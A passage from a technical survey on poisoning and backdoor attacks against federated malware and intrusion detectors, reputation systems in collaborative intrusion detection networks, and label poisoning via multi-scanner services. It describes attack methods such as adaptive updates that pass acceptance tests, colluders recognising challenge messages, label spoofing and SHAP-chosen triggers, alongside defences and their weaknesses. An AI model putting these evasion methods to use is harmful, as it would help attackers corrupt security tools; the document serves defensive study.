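Some schemes also check an update's direction. In *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), each site proves that its model is close to the server's clean model in both distance and direction. The server has to send that clean model to every site, so attackers know which model theirs must resemble.

ShieldFL uses two servers that each hold part of a decryption key. They add noise to the encrypted updates and measure how closely each one's direction matches a common baseline. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that ShieldFL adds the same noise to every update. If three sites' values are 2, 3 and 4 and the noise is 40, the masked values are 42, 43 and 44. Anyone who sees these and knows that the third site sent 4 can work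 out the noise, and then the other two values. Wu and colleagues conclude that one compromised site can expose everyone's updates, although the design is meant to be secure as long as the two servers do not collude.

Dong, Chen and colleagues, in *FLOD*, reduce each update to its signs, which record only whether each parameter should rise or fall. Two servers count the parameters on which a site's signs differ from those of an update trained on clean data. If site $i$ differs on $h_i$ parameters, its weight is

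$$\nu_i = \max(0,\ \tau - h_i)$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. With a threshold of 5, a site that differs on two parameters gets a weight of 3, and one that differs on six gets none. Enlarging an update has no effect, because a sign has no size. Nor does FLOD need an honest majority of sites, but both servers must follow the protocol and must not collude.

With 30% of sites malicious, image classifiers lost at most four percentage points of accuracy. But the attackers only sent random noise or falsified their labels. A backdoor that reverses the signs of a few parameters would barely change the count, so FLOD would probably let it through. Dong and colleagues also assume that all sites have similar data. Egger and Bitar note in *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) that earlier combinations of secure and robust aggregation fail when sites' data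 differ.

The next table shows the resources used in one round, excluding training time. The RoFL and ELSA figures are for 48 sites and 818,000 parameters, and the FLOD figures are for 50 sites and 507,000 parameters. The experiments used different hardware and networks, and Rathee and colleagues took RoFL's times from the RoFL paper.

| Scheme | What it checks | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
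| RoFL, all parameters | Size | 79 minutes | 11.4 GB |
| ELSA | Size | 18 seconds | 12.0 GB |
| FLOD | Signs | About 4.4 minutes, mostly preparation | About 12 GB between the servers |

CELEST has 750,000 parameters and trains in half-hour rounds. ELSA or FLOD could probably screen its updates within a round, but RoFL could do so only by checking a sample.

### PVBRF-ID: a test on industrial traffic

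Aljumaily and colleagues designed PVBRF-ID for intrusion detection across oilfield sites. A company's security centre might run one server and a contractor the other. As in FLTrust, the servers obtain their own update $\Delta_0$ from a small clean dataset in each round. Each site splits its update $\Delta_i$ between them, and they accept it if

$$\|\Delta_i\| \le 3.5\,\|\Delta_0\| \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_0) \ge -0.3$$

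The cosine is FLTrust's measure of how closely two updates agree in direction. The threshold is negative so that honest sites with unusual traffic can still pass. The servers learn only whether each update passed. They then average the accepted updates and publish records that let each site verify that its accepted update was included.

Aljumaily and colleagues ran the test on 222,947 network flows from Edge-IIoTset, a public collection of industrial traffic with 14 types of attack, and used no oilfield data. They divided the flows unevenly among ten simulated sites. The detector was a small neural network with 2,319 parameters. They measured macro-F1, the average F1 score over all classes, which gives a rare attack as much weight as normal traffic. Detectors that sites trained alone scored 0.536.

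In the table, two of the ten sites either reverse and enlarge their updates or plant a backdoor. In the adaptive attack, three sites that know the acceptance test push the model towards more errors with updates that only just pass. The trimmed mean and Multi-Krum work only if the server can read the updates.

| Rule | Macro-F1, no attack | Macro-F1, reversed updates | Macro-F1, adaptive attack | Backdoor success |
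|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.706 | 0.091 | 0.046 | 100% |
| Size check only | 0.706 | 0.691 | 0.039 | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.690 | 0.650 | 0.597 | 5% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.690 | 0.686 | 0.693 | 40% |
| PVBRF-ID | 0.708 | 0.696 | 0.571 | 100% |
| PVBRF-ID with clipping | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.641 | 99% |

The size check alone, which is roughly what RoFL and ELSA offer, was useless against the adaptive attack. Checking the direction of updates helped considerably, but only with a trustworthy reference. When the servers used the previous round's result as the reference instead of their own clean update, the attackers gradually took control of the reference. PVBRF-ID then rejected 97% of honest updates, and macro-F1 fell to 0.017.

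Multi-Krum did best against the adaptive attack, in which the attackers designed their updates to pass PVBRF-ID's test. But Multi-Krum accepted only 41% of updates from the most unusual third of sites, compared with 94% from the most typical third. PVBRF-ID accepted more than 99% of updates from both groups, but with a tighter size limit of $1.5\,\|\Delta_0\|$, it accepted only 34% from the unusual sites.

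PVBRF-ID did not stop ordinary backdoors at all, because their updates were small and pointed in much the same direction as the servers' own.

Privacy depends on the two servers not colluding, because their shares together revealed as much about a site's traffic as the readable update, though one share alone revealed nothing. Both servers must also follow the protocol, since one that cheats during the tests could change a decision without the published records showing it.

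The system sent 1.72 MiB per round, about 19 times as much as plain averaging. The total is small because the model is small, but a detector of CELEST's size would need roughly 0.5 GB with ten sites. These figures are partly estimates because Aljumaily and colleagues simulated four cryptographic components, including the secure comparison that decides whether an update passes. PVBRF-ID is therefore not yet a complete secure system.

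### Trust scores that sites apply themselves

*Federated Defense in the Medical Edge* (AL-Mashakbah, Alqammaz and colleagues, 2026) describes TW-Fed, a scheme for hospital networks in which the server judges trust from data separate from the masked updates. Each site sends a readable summary of 1,024 numbers alongside its masked update. The server scores the summary's direction, and in the next round the site multiplies its new update by that score before masking it.

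A malicious site can skip that multiplication, or send an honest summary with a poisoned update. AL-Mashakbah and colleagues acknowledge that the server cannot verify the weighting. They report that TW-Fed cut a backdoor's success rate from 91.5% to 6.8%, but this result provides little evidence about attackers who ignore their scores. The paper also reports 119,812 parameters for a model that, as described, would have about 45,000. These results are therefore weak evidence that TW-Fed can protect a real federation.

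### Noise and rare malware

Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one contributor's data changes the probability of any training result only by a limited factor. In federated learning, the server can provide this guarantee by clipping each site's update and adding random noise to the sum.

The same steps can weaken a backdoor, because clipping limits each attacker's influence and noise obscures small changes to the model. But they failed against the attack on DÏoT and in PVBRF-ID, where the backdoor still worked 99% of the time. That backdoor weakened only when the servers also capped each parameter of the combined update. The table shows the results with all three defenses.

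| Noise level $z$ | Backdoor success | Macro-F1, no attack | Privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 0.689 | 113 |
| 1 | 15% | 0.680 | 41 |
| 2 | 9% | 0.615 | 17 |

The bound in the privacy guarantee is a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance for failure. Even with the strongest noise here, this factor exceeds 20 million, so the guarantee is practically meaningless. Sites could hide their updates without secure aggregation by adding noise themselves, but Lycklama and colleagues note that this often takes too much noise to be practical.

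The loss of accuracy may fall mainly on rare malware. Lycklama and colleagues explain that models must memorise rare examples to learn them, and that noise limits memorisation. Noise that makes rare backdoors harder to plant therefore also makes rare malware families harder to learn. At the highest noise level, macro-F1 fell by 0.093 from PVBRF-ID's normal 0.708. Over 15 classes, that is about the same as one class's F1 falling from 1 to 0 and another's falling from 1 to 0.6. Aljumaily and colleagues do not report this loss for each class, and even their rarest attack had 1,001 flows, whereas many malware families have far fewer samples.

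In the earlier 20-site example, with a cap of 3.0, one site can move a weight by at most 0.15 per round. The noise in each weight has a standard deviation of $z$ times that amount, or 0.15 if $z = 1$. Over 30 rounds, a site that puts its whole update into one weight can move it by 4.5, while the noise typically adds up to only about 0.8. If the site spreads its update evenly over 2,319 parameters, it moves each by only about 0.09, far less than the noise. An attacker can choose to concentrate its update, but an honest site sends whatever its training produces. Noise could therefore hide the first reports of a new family more effectively than it stops a determined attacker.

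## Do reputation systems keep bad members out of intrusion detection networks?

Most of the defences described so far inspect updates to a joint model, but the members of a collaborative intrusion detection network may have no joint model and instead exchange opinions about individual events. A false opinion looks just like an honest one, so reputation systems record how often each peer has been right to help members decide which opinions to doubt.

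### Testing peers with known answers

Fung, Baysal and colleagues, in *Trust Management for Host-based Collaborative Intrusion Detection*, proposed a design in 2008 on which much later research builds. It connects detectors that run on individual computers. Each member registers with a certificate authority, which issues the cryptographic keys that identify it, and receives a list of peers. When its detector can't judge an event, the member proceeds as follows:

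1. It sends its peers a description of the event and asks them to rank the danger from 0 to 1.
2. It ignores any peer whose trust score is below a threshold, which was 0.8 in the simulations.
3. It averages the other answers, giving more weight to peers that are trusted or nearby, because computers in the same region tend to face similar attacks.

If $T_i$ is the trust in peer $i$, $D_i$ its weight for proximity and $R_i$ its answer, the result is

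$$R = \frac{\sum_i T_i D_i R_i}{\sum_i T_i D_i}$$

Suppose three equally close peers have trust scores of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.6, and rank an event at 0.8, 0.7 and 0. The third peer's trust score is below the threshold, so its answer is excluded and the trust-weighted average is 0.75. Including its answer would lower the average to 0.56.

Trust scores come from test messages. These look like real requests, but the sender already knows the answer. It may take them from a database of known malware or from an old intrusion that an administrator has confirmed. The sender gives each reply a score $S_k$ between 0 and 1 and calculates

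$$T = \frac{\sum_k S_k F^{t_k}}{\sum_k F^{t_k}}$$

where $t_k$ is the age of the reply and $F$ is the forgetting factor, set to 0.9 in the simulations. Older replies therefore count for less.

Peers may also answer "don't know", but this gradually moves their trust score towards 0.5, the score of a stranger, so a peer cannot keep a high score by always answering this way.

The tester can identify wrong answers without an honest majority because it already has the right ones. FLTrust's trust score has the same advantage because it relies on the server's own clean data.

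### What forgetting gains and costs

A simpler version of the formula shows what the forgetting factor does. If every answer is either good or bad, trust can be defined as

$$T = \frac{\text{good} + 1}{\text{good} + \text{bad} + 2}$$

A new member starts with a trust score of 0.5. An attacker who gives 100 good answers raises its score to 0.99, and can then give 100 bad answers before the score falls below 0.5.

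Now suppose both counts shrink by a tenth before each new answer. The count of good answers then never exceeds 10, so trust settles at 11/12, or about 0.92. The next table compares the two versions for a peer that has given 100 good answers and then turns malicious.

| | No forgetting | Forgetting factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before the first bad answer | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Bad answers needed to push trust below 0.8 | 25 | 2 |
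| Bad answers needed to push trust below 0.5 | 101 | 7 |
| Good answers then needed to get back above 0.8 | 308 | 13 |

Forgetting old answers makes the system react much faster, but it also erases the evidence against an attacker. A peer caught lying seven times in a row regains its influence after 13 good answers. It can then lie again, so it has little reason to rejoin under a new name.

### Allowing for uncertainty

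Three good answers are enough to bring a stranger's trust to 0.8 in the simple version, which is very little evidence. Fung, Zhang and colleagues (2011), in *Dirichlet-Based Trust Management for Effective Collaborative Intrusion Detection Networks*, addressed this by also measuring how uncertain a trust score is. They sorted answers into ten levels of satisfaction and calculated

$$T = \frac{\sum_i w_i \gamma_i}{\sum_i \gamma_i}$$

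where $w_i$ is the value of level $i$, and $\gamma_i$ is the number of answers at that level after forgetting, including some imaginary answers that represent the initial belief. With two levels worth 0 and 1, and one imaginary answer at each, this is the simple formula.

The Dirichlet distribution describes uncertainty about the probabilities of several outcomes, and it yields a standard deviation $\sigma$ for the trust score $T$. A member uses a peer's answers only if $T - 2\sigma$ reaches the threshold. In the two-outcome version without forgetting, a new peer with three good answers has a trust score of 0.8, but $\sigma$ is 0.16, so the lower bound is 0.47. The peer would need 13 good answers to pass.

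The 2011 design also penalises a peer more for underestimating a danger than for overestimating it. With the settings used in the simulations, if the right answer to a moderately difficult test is 0.5, an answer of 0.8 scores 0.37 and an answer of 0.2 scores 0.23. Members test a peer up to 20 times a day if its trust is close to the threshold, but only twice a day if they clearly trust or distrust it. New peers spend time on a probation list, where members test them but do not use their advice.

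### Sybils, new names and betrayal

Fung and colleagues rely on the certificate authority to keep out Sybils. In the 2011 version, the authority issues one identity for each combination of user and machine, and each identity must earn trust separately. This makes false identities hard to establish for someone with one computer, but much easier for a botnet operator, who controls many real machines. The identities may not need working detectors, because a member could forward test messages to its own peers and return their combined answer. Fung and colleagues point out this problem in the 2008 paper and leave it for future work. They did not simulate a Sybil attack in either paper.

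Both papers tested members that rejoin under a new name. In the 2011 simulation, newcomers needed four or five days of good behaviour to reach a trust of 0.8. Newcomers needed less than a day in an older system by Duma and colleagues, which gave them no initial score. Using more imaginary answers at the start lengthens the wait for members that rejoin, but also for honest newcomers.

In a betrayal attack, a member behaves well until its peers trust it and then starts to lie. An intruder who takes over an honest member can do the same without first earning trust. Fung and colleagues simulated a member with seven peers, one of which was an expert that turned malicious after 50 days. The quality of the combined advice dropped sharply on the first day, then recovered faster than it did in Duma's system, which had no forgetting factor. The forgetting factor therefore shortens the damage but does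 not prevent it, and an intruder may need only one day of bad advice to succeed.

The 2008 simulation measured the benefit of trust scores by counting infected detectors. It had 30 honest detectors and 10 dishonest experts, and every day an attack reached all of them. A detector counted as infected if it rated a high-risk attack as having little or no risk. Very few detectors became infected when members used the trust scores, and clearly more did when members trusted everyone equally.

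In their 2011 paper, Fung and colleagues also tested attackers who repeatedly lied for two days and then behaved well for six. The simulated member still detected intrusions well when most of its peers were malicious. But all the attackers in these simulations lied throughout their dishonest phases, including in reply to tests. In 2008, Fung and colleagues left experiments on collusion to future work, and in 2011 they argued that colluders could not do much harm because each member relies on its own tests.

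### Passing the tests and lying anyway

That argument fails if colluders can recognise the tests. With the simple formula, an attacker who answers every test correctly keeps a trust score of 0.92 even if it lies in response to every real request.

*PMFA* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2016) introduced the passive message fingerprint attack, in which colluding members compare the messages they receive to pick out the real requests. If a member sends a real request to all its peers at once but tests them one at a time with different questions, colluders could assume that any message several of them received is real. In both a simulated and a real network, the attackers lied in reply to real requests and kept the other members' trust. *Challenge-based collaborative intrusion detection networks under passive message fingerprint attack* (Li and Kwok, 2019) also describes attackers who recognise tests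 from the way members send them.

Members could make the tests harder to recognise by sending them in the same pattern as real requests. *Identifying Passive Message Fingerprint Attacks via Honey Challenge in Collaborative Intrusion Detection*, by Li, Meng and colleagues, proposes special test messages to expose attackers who recognise the tests. *Towards Securing Challenge-Based Collaborative Intrusion Detection Networks via Message Verification*, also by Li, Meng and colleagues, proposes a check on messages.

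Real requests can serve as tests too. In the 2011 design, members update their trust in a peer after an administrator establishes what a reported event was. This works well for false alarms, which an administrator will probably investigate, but less well when a peer has called an attack harmless, because the administrator may not investigate.

Meng, Luo and colleagues (2016) tested a cruder approach, the random poisoning attack, in *Design and Evaluation of Advanced Collusion Attacks on Collaborative Intrusion Detection Networks*. The attackers could not recognise tests and lied half the time. In a simulation with 20 members, two of three attackers stayed above the trust threshold of 0.8, and the third fell below it for several days. In a real network of 25 members at an information centre, all three stayed above it. In the simulation, attackers who always lied quickly lost the trust of other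 members.

These results are hard to explain. Meng and colleagues argue that attackers benefit because real requests far outnumber tests. That lets an attacker tell more lies for each one that a test catches, but it does not change the share of test answers that are wrong. An attacker that lies at random should fail about half the tests, so its trust should fall well below 0.8 unless the wrong answers still earned substantial partial credit.

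### Honest to some, dishonest to others

An attacker can also choose whom to deceive. In *Investigating the Influence of Special On–Off Attacks on Challenge-Based Collaborative Intrusion Detection*, Li, Meng and Kwok (2018) studied an attacker that always answers some peers truthfully and always lies to others. The target, member A, judges the attacker partly or wholly by what A's six other partners report. The next table shows A's trust in the attacker in a simulation with 15 members.

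| How A judges the attacker | Attacker lies to two of six partners | Attacker lies to three of six partners |
|---|---|---|
| Only by the partners' reports | Trust falls below 0.8 after about 15 days, but later recovers | Trust falls below 0.8 after 15 days and stays there |
| By the reports and its own tests, which the attacker answers truthfully | Trust stays just above 0.8 | Trust hovers around 0.8 |

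The researchers obtained similar results in a company network with 26 members. When A ran its own tests and the attacker lied to only two partners, trust never fell below the threshold.

The attack exploits the sharing of opinions about members, which Fung and colleagues deliberately left out of their design. If each member relied only on its own tests, the partners that received lies would soon stop listening to the attacker. Member A would still trust the attacker, but would also still get truthful answers. A would be in danger if the attacker later started lying to it too, as in a betrayal attack. Sharing opinions could warn A, but only if A gave two bad reports more weight than four good ones. That rule would also let two dishonest partners ruin an honest member's reputation.

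### Giving specialists more weight

A detector may be good at recognising one kind of attack and poor at another, which a single trust score doesn't capture. In *Design of Intrusion Sensitivity-Based Trust Management Model for Collaborative Intrusion Detection Networks*, Li, Meng and Kwok (2014) therefore added a measure called intrusion sensitivity, which describes how well a member detects a particular kind of intrusion. For example, a detector with many signatures for one type of virus would have a high sensitivity to it. They report that using this measure helped to identify malicious members. In *Evaluating the impact of intrusion sensitivity on securing collaborative intrusion detection networks*, Madsen, Li and colleagues (2018) found in simulations that it also helped against selective liars.

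Suppose five peers are equally trusted, but one is a specialist with a sensitivity of 0.9 to an attack and the other four have a sensitivity of 0.2. The specialist ranks an event at 1 and the others rank it at 0. A plain average of the rankings is 0.2, while an average weighted by sensitivity is 0.53. Weighting by sensitivity therefore helps when only one member recognizes a new threat, a case that robust aggregation rules handle badly.

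The same weights make a specialist a more attractive target, since an intruder who took over this one member would control more than half of the result. In a later paper, Li, Meng and colleagues acknowledged that assigning sensitivity values automatically was still a challenge, and they designed a model to do it. If a member's own claims or past test answers determined its sensitivity, an attacker could try to earn a high value for the threat it wanted to hide.

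### What a blockchain adds

Some designs store the network's records on a blockchain, a shared record in which each block contains a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the one before it. Anyone who changes an old entry therefore has to change every later block, and members with their own copies would notice. A member could not secretly delete its bad answers or later deny having given them. However, the blockchain also preserves false reports, so somebody still has to determine which reports are true.

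In the framework that Li, Wang and colleagues describe in *Towards A Blockchain-based Framework for Challenge-based Collaborative Intrusion Detection*, a member submits the answers it receives to the blockchain, where the other members check them against their own experience. The member then discards any that look suspicious. The next table shows the error rates in a simulated network of 50 members, three of which carried out the random poisoning attack. In the selective attack, the attackers lied to only some members.

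| Attack | Missed intrusions, without blockchain | Missed intrusions, with blockchain | False alarms, without blockchain | False alarms, with blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random lies | 33.3% | 10.8% | 34.8% | 11.9% |
| Selective lies | 31.2% | 12.2% | 28.4% | 11.1% |

In a real network of 80 members, error rates fell from around 30% to around 10%. These are large improvements, but the blockchain may not have caused them, because the new system also added a check by other members, and Li and colleagues did not test that check with an ordinary database. They also warn that whoever controls more than half of the members would probably control the outcome, and that this is easiest while the network is small. Most honest members may also reject a correct warning about a new threat because they don't recognise it.

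Carney, Dagher and colleagues (2025), in *FIDELIS*, use a blockchain for federated learning, with the members taking over the server's work. They point out that earlier systems of this kind penalised bad members but did not specify how to recognise a poisoned update. FIDELIS does this with a "judge", a small model that detects anomalies:

1. Each member trains a joint model on a public dataset and summarises how its parameters change in 45 numbers. It repeats this several times and trains a judge on the results.
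2. The members test all the judges on clean public data and choose one by encrypted vote.
3. Each member runs every update through the chosen judge and votes on whether to accept it.
4. The members average the updates that receive more than half of the votes.

The vote in the third step protects against members who misreport the judge's verdict. But all honest members use the same judge, so they will all accept any poisoned update it misses. Every member also has a copy of the judge and the public data, so attackers could test an update privately and adjust it until it passes.

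Carney and colleagues tested FIDELIS on photographs of cats and dogs. Malicious members relabelled dogs as cats in 35% of their data. The joint model remained more than 98% accurate with up to 35% of members malicious, though the paper gives no result for plain averaging. When a quarter of the members were malicious, the judge usually identified 95 to 100% of them in longer training runs, but its F1 score was mostly 70 to 75%. With 100 members, these figures imply that it also rejected updates from about 15 to 21 of the 75 honest ones. Security data differ far more between members than these photographs did, so an intrusion detection network could reject more of its honest members.

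FIDELIS keeps no reputation scores. Its blockchain records the votes, but in the next round FIDELIS treats a member whose update was rejected the same as every other member.

### Reputation as a weight in federated learning

Other federated systems do carry a member's record from one round to the next. The server or the other members score each site's contribution, and the score raises or lowers the site's reputation. With $T_i$ for that reputation and the other symbols as before, the new global model is

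$$G_t = G_{t-1} + \frac{\sum_i T_i\, d_i\, \Delta_i^t}{\sum_i T_i\, d_i}$$

RADAR carries reputations forward in this way, but FLTrust calculates new trust scores each round, so an earlier offence doesn't affect them.

Carrying scores forward helps against a site whose updates are often poor, but a backdoored update may not look poor. If a backdoored model gives the same answers as an honest one on every test example, any score based on those answers will also be the same, and the attacker's reputation will change exactly as an honest site's would.

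An attacker's reputation may rise above the average. Suppose 20 sites hold equal amounts of data, 19 have a reputation of 0.6, and the attacker has earned 0.92 by training well on common malware. The attacker's weight is then 7.5% instead of 5%, which also gives its backdoor more influence.

Adding a few samples of the targeted family to the tests may not be enough. The same problem arises in a network that exchanges opinions, where a member could answer honestly about everything except one malware family. Suppose one test message in 200 concerns that family, and members test one another ten times a day. The attacker then fails a test about once every 20 days. In the simple version with a forgetting factor of 0.9, its trust drops from 0.92 to 0.83, still above the threshold of 0.8, and then recovers. It would fall below the threshold only if the attacker failed another test within the next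 eight answers, which has about a 4% chance of happening. A stricter threshold would also exclude honest members that make occasional mistakes.

Tests that cover the targeted attack well can expose the attacker. RADAR reduced the influence of sites that mislabelled a single class of attack, because honest sites in the same group had that class in their own data. Fung and colleagues suggested in 2008 that members keep a separate trust score for each type of intrusion. A member that always fails on one malware family would have a score near zero for that family, however well it did on the others, but only if someone had samples to test it with.

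## How can shared malware labels and threat feeds be poisoned?

An attacker outside a federation can still influence detectors that learn from public sources. For example, the attacker can submit files to a multi-scanner service such as VirusTotal, and many companies may later train on those files.

### How votes become labels

A team that trains on a submitted file usually labels it malicious if enough of the service's roughly 70 engines flagged it.

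With $v_i = 1$ if engine $i$ flags the file and $v_i = 0$ if it does not, the label is "malicious" when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i \ge t$$

where $m$ is the number of engines and $t$ is the team's threshold.

There is no standard for how many antivirus engines must flag a file before researchers label it malicious. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 115 academic papers that used VirusTotal. Fifty counted a file as malicious if a single engine flagged it, and only four required at least half of the engines. EMBER, a widely used collection of Windows programs, requires at least 40 engines. Some teams leave out doubtful files. Yang and colleagues labelled an Android app benign if no engine flagged it and malicious if at least four did, and they discarded apps flagged by one to three.

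A low threshold lets a few mistaken engines determine the label, while a high one misses new malware that only some engines recognise. When Zhu and colleagues tested thresholds on files they knew to be malicious or harmless, values between 2 and 15 worked well for ordinary harmless programs. They worked much less well for harmless programs with deliberately obscured code, which some companies use to protect their software from copying.

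The verdicts also change over time. Zhu and colleagues took 14,423 new files and had 65 engines scan them every day for over a year. More than half of the verdict changes reversed the next day, and only 9% of files kept the same verdict from every engine after day 50. Setting a threshold for how many engines must flag a file smooths out many of these changes, but 104 of the 115 papers relied on verdicts from a single day.

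### Why seventy engines are not seventy opinions

Voting protects against mistakes only if the engines make them independently. Suppose 70 engines each wrongly flag 1% of harmless files, and a file is labeled malware when at least five engines flag it. If their mistakes are independent, about one harmless file in 1,400 will be mislabeled. If 11 of the engines share the same technology and always make the same mistakes, at least one in 100 will be.

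That number of related engines is realistic. *MalDICT* (2023), which presents several malware datasets, identified 11 products that used the BitDefender engine to some degree, often together with their own technology. Other products have the same owner or copy one another's results. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) describes earlier research that found five groups of engines whose verdicts changed at similar times. It also describes a study that modelled how engines influence one another and concluded that copying is widespread in the industry. An attacker who deceives one influential engine may therefore gain several votes.

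Teams can reduce this problem by counting matching answers from related engines as one vote. *ClarAVy* (2025), a tool that derives malware family names from antivirus results, does this. In the example above, the 11 shared mistakes would count as one vote, well below the threshold. But the tool can only group engines known to be related, and some correlations between engines remain unexplained.

Human experts could label malware without relying on antivirus engines, but their analysis is expensive. *MOTIF* (2021) took its family labels from published threat reports and contained 3,095 malware samples, which made it the largest public collection of its kind at the time. By comparison, EMBER has 600,000 labelled training files.

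### Engines learn from submitted files

Engines also learn from the files that people submit. *MalFusion* (G and Faloutsos, 2024) altered the text inside malware for small devices without changing what the malware did. The number of engines that detected it fell from about 25 to between two and three. Two weeks after the researchers submitted the altered files, about 20 engines detected them.

This quick response helps defenders, but the engines were flagging malware partly by its text alone. When G and Faloutsos put text from malware into a harmless sorting program that no engine had flagged, about 23 engines flagged it, and about 36 did a year later.

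The researchers also tested text that they had altered themselves, so the engines could have encountered it only in the submitted malware. About seven engines flagged harmless programs containing this text, and about 23 did so a year later. An attacker can therefore influence in advance what engines will treat as a sign of malware. The engines that detected the most malware also tended to flag more of these harmless programs.

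The harmless files were all versions of one 41-line program. Larger programs have more code of their own, so they might be harder to pass off as malware. Still, the rising numbers show that the engines did not correct these mistakes over time and that false verdicts can spread.

### Making harmless software look malicious

Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Under Siege*, used antivirus engines' reliance on known patterns to poison training labels, an attack they call label spoofing. The attacker takes a harmless app and adds a small piece of content that engines recognise from known malware. The app still behaves as before, but the engines flag it. The programs commonly used to turn apps into machine-learning features don't pick up the addition, so a detector trains on the features of an ordinary harmless app labelled "malicious".

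This attack trains detectors to reject legitimate software, whereas most attacks described so far hide malware. A dishonest company could use it to damage a competitor, and a government could use it to suppress an app on the pretext of security.

Lan and colleagues sent 160 altered apps to VirusTotal. Engines flagged all of them, an average of 13 out of 62 per app. As a control, the researchers submitted 20,284 apps that they had unpacked and repacked without adding anything. No engine flagged any of these, so the added content must have caused the alarms. Thirteen detections meet most of the thresholds in Zhu and colleagues' survey, but not EMBER's threshold of 40.

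The researchers then had VirusTotal delete the 160 apps and simulated the next stage to avoid contaminating public data. They trained detectors on about 33,000 apps, half of them malicious, and relabelled harmless apps equal to 1% of that total. The table shows the share of malware each detector caught when its threshold allowed false alarms on 0.1% or 1% of harmless apps. Drebin, MaMaDroid and MalScan are three ways of describing an app by its features.

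| Detector | 0.1% false alarms, no attack | 0.1% false alarms, poisoned | 1% false alarms, no attack | 1% false alarms, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, Drebin | 60.1% | 56.9% | 92.4% | 91.4% |
| Boosted decision trees, Drebin | 85.2% | 83.9% | 96.5% | 96.0% |
| Neural network, Drebin | 54.9% | 43.3% | 90.3% | 88.3% |
| Random forest, MaMaDroid | 60.0% | 56.4% | 85.8% | 85.0% |
| Random forest, MalScan | 67.8% | 66.0% | 88.4% | 88.5% |

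Only the neural network's detection rate fell much, and only at the stricter setting. Every drop at that setting was smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, so a developer comparing two runs could easily mistake it for chance. Seriously reducing overall detection took far more poisoned data. With 20% of the training data relabelled, the neural network caught 8% of malware at the stricter setting, while the boosted trees still caught 72%.

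A targeted attack needed much less poisoned data. Lan and colleagues chose the TikTok app as the victim and added five slightly different copies of it, labelled malicious, to the training data. These copies made up 0.015% of the total. The next table shows how often the detector then flagged the real app in ten training runs.

| Detector | Real app flagged, 1% false alarms | Real app flagged, 0.1% false alarms |
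|---|---|---|
| Linear model, Drebin | 100% | 0% |
| Boosted decision trees, Drebin | 100% | 0% |
| Neural network, Drebin | 80% | 60% |
| Random forest, MaMaDroid | 100% | 90% |
| Random forest, MalScan | 100% | 80% |

Detection of other malware changed little. At the stricter setting, the boosted trees flagged TikTok in every run once there were 500 copies, but the linear model never flagged it, even with 1,000. A company that tolerates few false alarms may therefore be safer, depending on its model. TikTok was the only target, so the results may differ for apps whose features are less like TikTok's.

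Lan and colleagues also tested a filter that discards training examples whose labels disagree with those of their nearest neighbours. At its looser setting, the filter did almost nothing against 100 copies, and the detectors still flagged the real app in 90 to 100% of runs. The copies are one another's nearest neighbours and all have the same false label, so the filter tends to keep them. Krum has a similar weakness when colluding sites send nearly identical updates.

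At the stricter setting, one version of the filter stopped the attack on both random forests, but the share of malware caught fell from 56% to 9% for one forest and from 63% to 13% for the other. With the neural network, the same version raised the attack's success rate from 30% to 80%.

An allow-list of trusted developer signatures offers more direct protection. Changing an app invalidates its developer's digital signature, so antivirus companies could accept original apps with trusted signatures even if the detector flags them. This would protect well-known apps but might leave out small developers, and the mislabelled copies would stay in the training data. Lan and colleagues also suggest adding features that cover the overlooked parts of apps and looking for nearly identical apps with conflicting labels.

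### Getting malware accepted

Most malware authors want the opposite error, in which malware is classified as harmless. They can cause it by planting a trigger in harmless files that are correctly labelled. The attack by Severi and Meyer chooses the trigger using SHAP, which explains a model by estimating how strongly each feature pushes a verdict towards "malicious" or "benign". The attacker can then see which features have the most influence and which values provide so little evidence either way that a few poisoned files can change how the model treats them.

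Severi and Meyer tested the attack on EMBER with 6,000 poisoned files, 1% of the training data. When the attacker could change any feature, a trigger of eight features reduced detection of malware carrying it from 100% to less than 3%. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average. When the attacker was limited to the 17 features that the researchers' tool could alter in real programs, the same kind of detector still caught between 56% and 83% of the malware, depending on how they chose the trigger.

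The strongest triggers were also the easiest to find. When the trigger contained unusual values, an anomaly filter removed all 6,000 poisoned files and detection returned to 99%. When the trigger imitated combinations common in harmless software, the filter found only 204 of the poisoned files and wrongly removed 8,927 clean ones. With that trigger, however, the detector still caught 83% of the malware. The attack is also limited because only 61 to 66% of the malware files still worked in a test environment after a trigger was added.

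Defenders can also inspect the finished detector. Yang and colleagues applied a method that trains thousands of models, half of them with random backdoors, then trains another classifier to tell the two groups apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.919 at recognising detectors poisoned by Severi and Meyer's attack. Yang and colleagues' own attack, Jigsaw Puzzle, which protects a single malware family, evaded the method. But they used 4% poisoned data for the older attack and 0.1% for their own, and tested the two attacks on different detectors, so Jigsaw Puzzle's selectiveness may not be the only reason it was harder to find.

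A simpler check is to test each malware family separately after every retraining. Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Being Single Has Benefits*, set aside 20 samples from each of 234 families and raised an alarm if detection of any family fell by more than 20 percentage points. This exposed about 99% of attacks on whole families, with few false alarms. Poisoning 1% of the training data in those attacks had reduced average detection of the chosen family from 95% to 47%. The check would probably miss the Jigsaw Puzzle backdoor, because a detector with it still recognises the family's samples when they lack the trigger.

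Shapira and colleagues also designed an attack that protects only one malware file. The attacker adds a trigger to that file and to harmless files that resemble it. To make the file completely undetectable, the attacker had to poison an average of 7.5% of the training data for a neural network and 8.7% for boosted trees. The family check caught almost none of these attacks. However, the attack is very laborious, because it requires poisoning at least 45,000 EMBER files, and the researchers estimate that poisoning real public sources would take a few million files.

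### When evasion becomes poisoning

An attacker doesn't need a trigger if antivirus engines mislabel malware. If enough engines miss a disguised malware file, it can enter a training set labeled as harmless and cause detectors trained on that set to miss similarly disguised malware.

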